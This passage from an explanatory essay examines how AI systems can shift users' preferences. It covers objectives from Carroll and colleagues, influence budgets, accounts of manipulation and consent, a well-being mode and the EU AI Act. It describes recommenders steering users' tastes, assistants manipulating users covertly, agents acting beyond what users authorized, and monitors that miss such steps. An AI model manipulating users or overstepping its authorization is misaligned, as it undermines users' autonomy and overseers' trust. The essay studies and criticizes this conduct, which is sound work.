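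Initial reward looks safer because the AI gains nothing from what the person comes to want later, but it can preserve harmful preferences the person already has. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the best policy under those preferences keeps him one, and converts him again if he recovers. Recording his preferences again every month may not help, because he will ask to stay as he is. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a client's wishes while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought could keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

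### The reluctant poet

An AI that optimizes a person's initial reward can also push them away from the wishes it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate living as a poet once he became one.

Judged by Derek's initial wishes, the best policy is to get him writing and keep him at it. From then on, he rates every step at −10. The AI gains nothing from his new aversion but causes it anyway, because living the life he wanted makes him stop wanting it. Natural shifts reward leads to the same policy, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone. Under real-time reward, the AI converts Bob but leaves Derek alone.

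Whether the AI has wronged Derek depends partly on how much a lost ambition should count. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for the thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. If Parfit is right, the AI should let Derek stop as soon as he has lost the ambition. If Parfit is wrong, there may be some reason to hold Derek to it, though −10 a step for life is a lot to ask of him.

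### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing a single judge. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π when the person in cognitive state θ evaluates every step, including steps at which she will be in some other state. With π₀ as the policy of doing nothing, the condition is

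EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

Inaction always passes the first requirement. To avoid choosing it when a better policy exists, ParetoUD also rejects any policy if another passing policy is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Over ten steps, the natural Bob gives inaction 100 points. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at just one step, his score falls to 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes it. Each further step with conspiracy theories lowers his score by another 110 points. The converted Bob would welcome these steps, since each raises his own score by 200, but he can't overrule the veto. The example of Diana's personal trainer uses the same numbers, so her tired self can veto every nudge to exercise.

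ParetoUD can allow influence when every version of the person considers inaction the worst option. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can encourage either choice, and the stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all prefer either career to staying stuck. ParetoUD therefore rules out inaction, but it doesn't determine which career the AI should encourage.

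Lessons could pass the same way. A student who wants 75 and one who would settle for 60 may both prefer to know more algebra. The student who wants 75 would veto a talk that only lowered her standard. However, Θ includes every state the AI could put her in. If a persuasive assistant could make her hate mathematics, the version of her who hates it can veto the lessons, even if the assistant never changes her in that way.

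The condition can also permit influence that looks harmful. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. His rating of each day then falls from −1 to −5, because he is disappointed and worried. ParetoUD still selects this policy. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, and each compares the two outcomes with his own level of worry held fixed, so the comparison excludes the worry that the AI adds. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that people in their model cannot directly express a preference about being influenced, and suggest adding a way to do so.

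Conflicting evaluations can also be combined without a veto. Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that someone facing a decision that will change his values should treat himself as a collective of selves, and those selves' views could be weighed against each other. The result then depends on the weights. If both Bobs count equally, each step with conspiracy theories loses 110 points by the natural Bob's evaluation and gains 200 by the other's, so the collective favours conversion. The natural Bob would need nearly twice the other's weight to prevent it. As with real-time reward, the sum also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale.

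Carroll and colleagues accept that requiring unambiguous desirability will often rule out everything a designer could build, and say this may be a reason to ask whether the system should exist. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled what is best for someone who changes.

### Penalizing a recommender for changing tastes

A designer can also put a price on influence. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it, and training it to avoid large changes. The estimate comes from a model of the user:

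1. The model takes a record of the feeds a user saw and the items she chose, and estimates her current preferences.
2. An assumed rule turns those preferences into predicted choices: the better an item matches them, the more likely she is to pick it. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the choices that users really made.
3. To test a new recommender, the model simulates her choice from a feed, adds it to the record, and estimates her preferences again. Repeating this gives a forecast of how they would develop.

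The researchers define "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalize departures from them. They don't try to say which changes are good. One crude version of safe shifts assumes the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. The other uses the preferences she would develop if the recommender chose at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

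For each item x that the user picks, let r(u, x) be its value to someone with preferences u. The penalized recommender maximizes the total of

r(u_now, x) + ν₁ r(u_start, x) + ν₂ r(u_random, x)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. An item that appeals only to her altered tastes scores well on the first term and badly on the other two. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

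The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences started close together. They made users with certain other preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving people there. These are the average scores over ten steps:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
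| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender shifted most users' tastes into one small region, and by the end they were choosing things they would have got nothing from at the start. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to both kinds of safe shift. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight expense but a company might not. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum.

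Those figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained on their learned model of those users instead, the penalized recommender still reached 15.52. But the model overestimated the sum for the recommender trained without a penalty, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on the model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm done by the unpenalized one.

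Carroll and colleagues caution that real people's preferences depend on much more than which items are available, and that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. The preferences their model infers are also closer to momentary inclinations than to long-term goals. A recommender can still change someone if the gain outweighs the penalty, whereas a path-specific objective does not reward that gain.

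### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes fixed limits. Kanwal and Tran consider influence on preferences unavoidable and often valuable, and they object that requiring unambiguous desirability would too often lead to inaction. Their AI maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being, using only policies that meet certain constraints.

They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. Inner coherence limits how much conflict between these layers may build up. For example, someone might work longer hours to support her family, until those hours keep her from looking after it. An assistant that cleared the student's evenings could cause a similar conflict between her exam goal and her commitment to her sister.

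Reflective endorsement requires that the user, looking back on the whole experience with the preferences she has at the end, does not strongly prefer another course that was readily available.

The third constraint is an influence budget. At each time t, it compares the person's average preferences under the AI's policy with her average preferences under a baseline policy. Call the distance between them Δ(t). The budget has a total cap B and a per-step cap δ:

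Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

The baseline can be something other than inaction. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor, so an assistant would use none of its budget if it made the student like algebra as much as a tutor would have.

Under two further constraints, the person's factual errors must not grow on average, and the AI must keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran call all this a sketch and have not tested it on people or in simulation.

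### A budget for the student's bedtime

Kanwal and Tran's budget covers preferences, but the same arithmetic can be applied to a bedtime. The student's bedtime in the earlier example would drift from eleven to one over six weeks, or 20 minutes a week. Suppose the designer allows a gap of at most 60 minutes in any week and 240 minutes in total.

| Plan (invented figures) | Gap from baseline in weeks 1 to 6, in minutes | Total | Result |
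|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her bedtime at eleven | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 420 | Breaks both caps |
| Halve the drift | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 210 | Allowed |
| An hour earlier than baseline throughout | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 360 | Breaks the total cap |
| Eleven o'clock in exam week only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 120 | 120 | Breaks the per-step cap |

If the change were measured from her starting bedtime instead, the first plan would use none of the budget, so the choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the caps.

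A budget also counts changes in either direction equally. Keeping her up an hour later than the baseline would use as much of it as getting her to bed an hour earlier, so a designer needs other constraints to distinguish help from harm. The formula compares averages, so an assistant equally likely to do either would use none of the budget. The designer could keep the two changes from cancelling out by measuring the gap in each possible outcome before averaging.

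Lasting benefits also use a lot of the budget. If the assistant helped her settle into a bedtime 20 minutes earlier than she would otherwise have kept, it would use 20 minutes of the budget every week and use it up after twelve weeks, however pleased she was.

### Who sets the numbers

Kanwal and Tran leave open the caps, the baseline and the measure of distance. They say that each choice reflects both evidence and values, and that their proposal is partly meant to make these choices explicit. Stating the choices openly is better than hiding them in a reward, but it doesn't give a designer a reason to set a cap at 60 minutes rather than 30. The company that sets the cap may also profit from a generous one. Carroll and colleagues note that the difficulties they describe arise even when a system is designed purely for the user's welfare, and that commercial pressure adds to them.

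Users could set their own caps, and some would choose zero. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position or tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. That doesn't mean the other 82% agreed to be influenced. Respondents also attached conditions to some preferences, such as "unless expressly requested", which a single number can't capture. The student might let an AI move her bedtime by up to two hours but not change her friendships at all.

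### Measuring a hidden state

Kanwal and Tran's AI has to infer preferences from what people say and do, and they review evidence that asking about preferences helps to form them. If the assistant asks the student every week whether she would be happy with 60, asking may lead her to think that 60 is reasonable.

People's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's changing judgements about who should receive a kidney and finds it hard to separate real changes of mind from inconsistency. The AI should update its target if the change is real, but ignore the latest answer if it is noise. With a budget for how much a person may be changed, a noisy measure could show a breach where nothing happened or hide a real shift.

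Carroll and colleagues reply to a similar objection to their own model, which assumes that the designer knows every version of the person. They say the assumption strengthens their argument, because the eight objectives have problems even when the designer has perfect knowledge. This reply defends their conclusion about the objectives, but it doesn't help someone enforce a cap.

### Slow drift

A cap on speed alone would let an assistant change someone completely, as long as it did so slowly. Kanwal and Tran present the per-step cap as a limit on speed, but their formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at each moment. The formula therefore limits slow drift, as the first plan for the student's bedtime shows, but it can still allow a sudden swing. An assistant could move her bedtime from an hour after the baseline one week to an hour before it the next, a change of two hours,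 without breaking the 60-minute cap. Limiting speed as well would require a further cap on how much the gap may change from week to week.

A budget can still miss gradual drift if the designer keeps resetting the baseline. Suppose an assistant lowers the student's target by one mark a week, and the designer resets the baseline to her latest target each week. The recorded gap never exceeds one mark, but after 15 weeks her target has fallen from 75 to 60. Recording her target again is useful in path-specific training, but with a budget it hides earlier influence.

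Small changes can also add up across people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on the work of Carroll and colleagues and of Kanwal and Tran, and considers a population instead of one user. If an assistant lowered a million students' targets by two marks each, it might stay within every student's budget and still change what the year group considers a good result. Kanwal and Tran expect such cases to be harder than single-user ones, because people also shape each other's preferences.

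### Approval after the fact

Reflective endorsement relies on the person's view at the end, which the AI may have shaped. Pettigrew discusses this worry, which the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about judging a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards. People may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would endorse his conversion.

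An AI could also choose when the person judges the outcome. Under final reward, the best policy for Derek keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then leaves him alone. His old ambition apparently returns once he stops, so when he gives his final judgement, he approves of the time he spent writing, even though he hated it then.

Kanwal and Tran's framework partly addresses this, because reflective endorsement is only one of its constraints. Converting Bob would probably exceed any sensible influence budget, whatever he said afterwards. But the student's target could fall from 75 to 70 without exceeding her budget, and by week six she might sincerely call 70 a good result. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. If that period began before the lessons did, her earlier self, who asked for 75, could object to the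 change. But she might object just as strongly to a lower target that she would have chosen for herself after taking a job in week three.

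## Deciding which levers are allowed

The student's target could fall from 75 to 70 because the assistant showed her accurate practice scores, or because it kept hinting that she would embarrass herself by aiming higher. Under an influence budget, both count as a drop of five marks. To tell them apart, a designer has to look at how the assistant caused the change and whether the student agreed to that method.

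### What counts as manipulation

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Tonya plans to do something other than what Irving wants, and his reasons haven't persuaded her. He could exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to withdraw his friendship. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

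Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. That fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, but Tonya can still reason about what to do whichever tactic Irving picks. Others define it as trickery, which includes exaggeration, or as pressure short of coercion, which includes nagging, but neither definition covers both tactics. The philosopher Robert Noggle has tried to cover both by defining manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Tonya might form a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, or give in against her own better judgement. But it is unclear whether people who yield to pressure always act against their better judgement.

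A designer may not need a definition of manipulation. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that matter for AI: an incentive to change people, an intent to do so, harm, and covertness, meaning the degree to which people are unaware of what the system is doing to them.

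Carroll and colleagues object to treating all intentional influence on a person as manipulation, which some researchers would do as a precaution. They argue that teaching software would then count as manipulative, even when a student has knowingly asked for it.

### Agreeing to the means

The student asked for a higher mark but not for an earlier bedtime. Medicine has long made a similar distinction between wanting to get well and agreeing to an operation, so a surgeon has to ask the patient first.

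How the surgeon asks matters too. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulated consent isn't valid, though they disagree about what counts as manipulation. Patients may be more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. Some people see nothing wrong with choosing the wording that gets a yes, since the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival off the train on the way to a job interview. Likewise, the assistant has to describe an earlier bedtime somehow, but it shouldn't pick the wording most likely to make the student agree.

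AI agents sometimes act without checking what the user allows. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 596 records of agents at work, most of them synthetic, to test whether other models can spot unsafe behaviour that nobody provoked. One of its audit questions is whether the user authorized the action. An agent fails if the user asks it to compare hotels and it books one. It fails a separate check if it has permission to transfer money but doesn't confirm the recipient and the amount. By the same standards, an assistant asked to help a student get a higher mark oversteps if it cancels her choir practice. If she has told it to cancel one rehearsal, it should still check which one she means.

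On the synthetic records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at judging whether a whole record was safe. It scored only 36 at finding the risky steps and naming the exact type of failure, and no model reached 37 on that task. These scores cover several kinds of failure, so they don't show how well models recognize missing permission. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an automated monitor will find the moment when its assistant exceeded a request.

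An assistant that asked permission for everything would be useless. A tutor, for example, can't ask before every hint. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes giving a personal assistant a standing mandate that lasts beyond a single task and that the user can revoke. Within it, the assistant decides whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent. Ferreira works for an AI company and presents a theory without experiments. The student's mandate might let the assistant move study sessions and suggest bedtimes, but not change anything that involves other people.

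Ferreira also distinguishes the power to revoke a mandate from the power to shut the system down. The company that runs the assistant may hold the off switch, but the student should be able to take back control of her calendar without asking the company.

### Disclosing the influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her decision. Persuasion and coercion are both open, although coercion, unlike persuasion, is usually wrong.

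On this view, the assistant that made its lessons duller after ten o'clock manipulated the student, even if she needed the sleep. If it had told her what it was doing, she could have chosen whether to go to bed or ask for the interesting version.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that only empirical tests can show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. For example, a trial could check whether students whose lessons quietly got duller were less able to explain why they had started going to bed earlier.

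Being open about an influence doesn't always make it acceptable. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and people who use guilt often make what they want obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt-tripping is a failed attempt to do it covertly. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager has no reason to hide anything, because nagging works openly. Companion apps that plead with users not to leave are just as open.

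Disclosure can also mislead by being incomplete. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness assistant that claims to optimize for the user's health but also optimizes for how much she uses it. Each statement it makes about health may be true, but she needs to know about the other goal to judge its advice.

Even an honest company may not be able to disclose everything. Carroll and colleagues point out that designers don't always understand the strategies their systems learn, and that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. A company can at least disclose what it trained the assistant to achieve and which changes the assistant may make.

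Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes a form of this test. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

### Reasons, feelings and pressure

Another proposal is to allow only influence that works by giving people reasons. Gabriel and colleagues call this rational persuasion and consider it generally unproblematic. A fitness assistant uses rational persuasion when it explains that exercise is good for the heart, but not when it exploits a user's worries about her body with a pop-up telling her to keep going so that she is "date ready".

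Taken strictly, this test rules out too much. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, but few people would call the pictures manipulative. On some German motorways, painted lines get closer together before a dangerous stretch, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. The lines work through an illusion rather than by giving drivers a reason, but they probably prevent crashes.

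For feelings, a better question may be whether they fit the facts. Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. If the student has said how much she wants a university place, the assistant can fairly remind her how disappointed she would be to miss it, but not tell her that her sister will be ashamed of her.

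Changes to the student's surroundings need a different answer, because silencing her phone at ten doesn't involve giving her reasons. If she chose that setting after thinking about it, she has already weighed her reasons, and the assistant doesn't have to persuade her again every night. If the assistant silenced her phone without asking, it gave her no chance to weigh them.

The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits software well because it doesn't require a plan to deceive. On his view, a manipulator chooses a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. An assistant trained to send whichever message gets a student to revise will send her a useful fact or a guilt trip, depending on which works. Under Klenk's account, this way of choosing is a problem even when the assistant happens to send the fact.

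Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted such rules. Anthropic's constitution forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and it allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbade models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts.

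### Refusing and undoing

A user can be free to refuse and still find it hard to do so. The Stanford encyclopedia describes a patient who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) discusses "sludge", design that works against people's interests, often by making something slow or needlessly complicated. If the student can accept an earlier bedtime with one tap but must answer six questions to decline it, the assistant has hardly asked for her consent.

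Being able to undo a change is a stronger safeguard than being able to refuse it, because it also helps people who didn't think to refuse. Some AI safety researchers judge a change in someone's values mainly by whether that person could direct and correct it.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, state a related condition formally. Let Q be the set of lives open to someone before an AI acts, and Q′ the set open to her afterwards. Let v(b) rate a life b separately on each thing she values, such as her studies, her singing and her family. The set M(Q, v) contains her best lives, meaning those that no other life in Q matches on everything and beats on something. An interaction is permissible only if

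for every b in M(Q, v), there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b)

where ≥ means at least as good on every count. Suppose one of her best lives includes the choir, and losing her place leaves her no other life that is as good for her singing without being worse for something else. The assistant has then broken the condition, however much her mark rises. Scoring everything in exam marks would have hidden this.

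The condition treats her values as fixed (London and Heidari leave changes in values for later work), so it can protect her place in the choir but not her target of 75. Being able to undo a change doesn't protect the target well either, because a student who has become content with 60 no longer wants to undo it.

Sometimes a person wants help sticking to a decision that she may later try to reverse. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as plausible that Irving does the right thing on balance, but that it would have been better to help her without manipulation. An assistant can often avoid this problem by asking the user in advance. For example, the student could decide on Sunday how hard it should be to unlock her phone on Wednesday night.

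### Endorsement from outside the assistant's influence

Asking in advance also addresses a weakness of reflective endorsement, that the AI may have shaped the person who gives it. If the student says before her first lesson which changes she would welcome, the assistant can't have influenced her answer.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference she could express. A meta-preference is a preference about what to prefer, such as wanting to enjoy algebra more. A preference-change preference is about how the change happens. She might be glad to develop a taste for algebra by solving good problems, but not by having the assistant make everything else seem dull. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't understand. Learning and deliberately shaping one's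 own character don't have this problem.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of any changes in themselves. They warn that some answers will conflict with the platform's interests and that acting on other answers may be unethical. For example, a student could ask the assistant to make her feel worthless whenever she stops revising.

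Designers might instead try to work out what she would want if she were calm and fully informed and had plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that this standard is also disputable, since some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. They add that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary desire. For example, a student who vaguely wishes she were a morning person may still love her late evenings.

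People can't give fully informed approval to some changes in advance. Becoming a parent or choosing a career can change what a person values, and she can't know what it will be like until she has done it. Gabriel and colleagues cite the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues that even honest persuasion can be morally wrong in such cases, because people have a right to discover through their own choices who they will become. If the student is wondering whether to give up mathematics for singing, an assistant scored on her exam mark is a poor adviser, even if everything it tells her is true.

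Anthropic's constitution uses a similar standard for dependence. It accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection.

### People who never agreed

The student's choir and sister haven't agreed to anything. London and Heidari describe an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home. She doesn't operate it and may not know it is there, but it affects her more than it affects the people who bought it.

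An assistant can't avoid every effect on other people. If the student decides to leave the choir, it loses a singer, but she is still free to go. Gabriel and colleagues describe harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests. By that definition, the choir has no right to her Tuesday evenings, but it has a legitimate interest in the assistant not lying about why she is absent.

Changing a user's sleep can physically endanger other people. A student may accept several sleepy weeks to treat her insomnia, but she can't consent on behalf of other drivers, whom she might hit if she falls asleep at the wheel. An assistant that suggests restricting her time in bed therefore has to ask whether she drives, even if she finds the question intrusive.

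### A well-being mode with chosen roles

The tests so far are meant to limit influence. *Position* argues that companies should also offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode in which the AI is optimized for the user's long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarizing. The paper compares the new mode to a good mentor or therapist, whom people trust partly because they will say unwelcome things.

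The user would choose one of three roles for the AI. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. If the student wanted to revise until two in the morning, a concierge would put it in her calendar. A collaborator would weigh the pros and cons with her. A coach might point out that it would be her third late night that week and that she had wanted to be rested for Friday's test. The coach would have to base its objection on her own goals or on evidence, and she could overrule it, change her goal or switch roles.

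This needs changes to training as well as a new menu. The paper gives the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and users are likely to rate it well, but weeks of the same answer could keep her from facing what is going on. The paper therefore proposes following up with willing users days or weeks later to measure regret and progress towards their goals, first to evaluate the mode and later perhaps to train it. In this mode, the AI would also watch for patterns such as disrupted sleep, repeated requests for reassurance or growing dependence. If it noticed one, it could slow down, point it out and ask whether she wanted the AI to take a different role.

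Critics could object that this is paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. People disagree about what a good life is, and a company that trains a coach has to choose one view. *Position* replies that users choose the mode, can leave it, and get an explanation whenever the coach pushes back. It concedes that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and says someone should audit them.

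The reply works well for a student who picks the coach knowing what it will do. It works less well if the company turns the mode on by default, or describes it as the one for people who care about themselves. But a user who can always switch the coach off may do so on the night she most needs a challenge. The paper accepts this risk, and heavy-handed guidance might drive people away.

Choosing a coach also doesn't authorize everything a coach might do. The student has agreed to hear objections, so the coach can argue with her about her bedtime, but she hasn't agreed to let it change her alarm. A coach trained to reduce regret could also score well by persuading her that her mistakes didn't matter. A well-being mode therefore needs limits on its methods at least as much as an ordinary assistant does.

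Critics also worry that tracking someone's well-being for months requires intimate data. The paper agrees that measurement should be optional, minimal and private, but argues that companies already shape people's long-term outcomes by optimizing for engagement, and that nobody audits the results.

### When holding back fails the user

An assistant with strict enough limits could watch the student make an obvious mistake and do nothing. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices. The other includes withholding useful advice or failing to stop a drunk guest from driving home.

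London and Heidari illustrate justified interference with two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but, distracted by the conversation, steps onto a downtown train. The other pulls him off by the hand. They argue that overriding a competent adult's choice is justified only under four conditions:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose after proper thought, given his own goals and values.
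2. The person is unaware of some fact that would change his choice.
3. There is no way to tell him in time.
4. The burden on him doesn't outweigh what he would otherwise lose. Grabbing his hand passes, but injuring him or stopping the whole train would not.

An assistant will rarely meet the third condition, because it can usually just tell the student. An exception might be if she forgot to set an alarm and is still asleep an hour before the exam. Ringing her phone would then meet all four conditions. Secretly making lessons dull for six weeks would fail the third, because the assistant could tell her on any of those nights.

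The same condition shows how an assistant can be useful without acting in secret. If a designer worried about influence forbade a study assistant to mention sleep, a student with insomnia would hear nothing about a treatment that large trials support. She might spend the six weeks on extra lessons that she is too tired to follow. The assistant could have told her that treatment exists, explained that it can make people sleepier at first, and asked whether she was interested. A ban on hidden methods and unapproved changes would protect her from almost everything that a ban on the topic would.

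The AI should limit how often it asks. If the user says no, a reminder after a terrible week seems reasonable, but one every evening is nagging. London and Heidari also stress that people may reasonably choose less rest than others think they need. Someone who works long hours because she finds her work fulfilling isn't making a mistake, and respect for her life plan counts against forcing her to take time off.

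### What the law forbids

European law is narrower than the companies' rules. The 2021 draft of Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues quote, would have banned subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Its wording, which Gabriel and colleagues quote, would ban a technique only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

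The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept this structure, and the ban has applied since February 2025. It restricts means only when they come with significant harm. An assistant that tricked the student into sleeping more would probably be legal, since the trick does her no serious damage. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission says that a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm. Susser and colleagues would still call that manipulation, though they accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify it.

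Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Parliament's version counted known or predicted personality traits as vulnerabilities, which might have covered a student the assistant identified as easily made to feel guilty. The final text covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

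Deception by an AI is also hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues report that most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence, and there is little precedent on the intent of an algorithm. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood a message. That test is hard to apply when software wrote the message for a particular person at a particular moment.

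Rules for wellness apps depend largely on what the maker claims. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has generally not enforced its medical device requirements for low-risk products that promote general wellness, including better sleep. An app whose maker claims it treats insomnia faces stricter rules, which protect people from unproven treatments. But a sleep app can qualify as a wellness product without asking its users which methods they accept.

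### Applying the tests to the student

The table below applies the tests to the student, who has asked only for a higher mark. Another designer could reasonably fill in some cells differently. The last row shows what the assistant might do until she gives further instructions.

| Test | Sleep | Routine and surroundings | Mood and beliefs | Wants and standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has she agreed to the means? | Not yet, but the assistant can ask | Probably to study sessions, but not to losing choir or dinners | To teaching and honest feedback, but not to guilt | No, unless she asks for help caring less about marks |
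| Can the assistant disclose it? | Yes, by explaining why a lesson ends early | Yes, by showing her each change first | Partly, since nobody may know why a phrase works on her | Partly, since slow changes are hard to notice |
| Does it work through reasons? | Advice does, but duller lessons don't | Suggestions do, and a silenced phone can if she chose it | Accurate facts and fitting emotions do | Honest practice scores do, but constant discouragement doesn't |
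| Can she refuse or undo it? | She can change her bedtime back, but not recover a lost week | She can unsilence her phone, but may not regain her solo | She can end a chat, but a belief may outlast it | Poorly, because she may no longer want to |
| Would she have endorsed it beforehand? | Ask before the first lesson, along with any health risks | Ask separately about study time, free time and other people | Ask how bluntly she wants the assistant to challenge her | Ask what would be a good reason to lower her target |
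| Could it harm others? | Yes, if she drives while sleepy | Yes, if the assistant breaks her commitments | Yes, if it turns her against friends or family | Little directly, though small shifts add up across many students |
| Suggested starting rule | Offer advice and change nothing without a yes | Rearrange study sessions and ask about everything else | Teach and encourage, without pressure | Report her progress honestly and leave the target to her |
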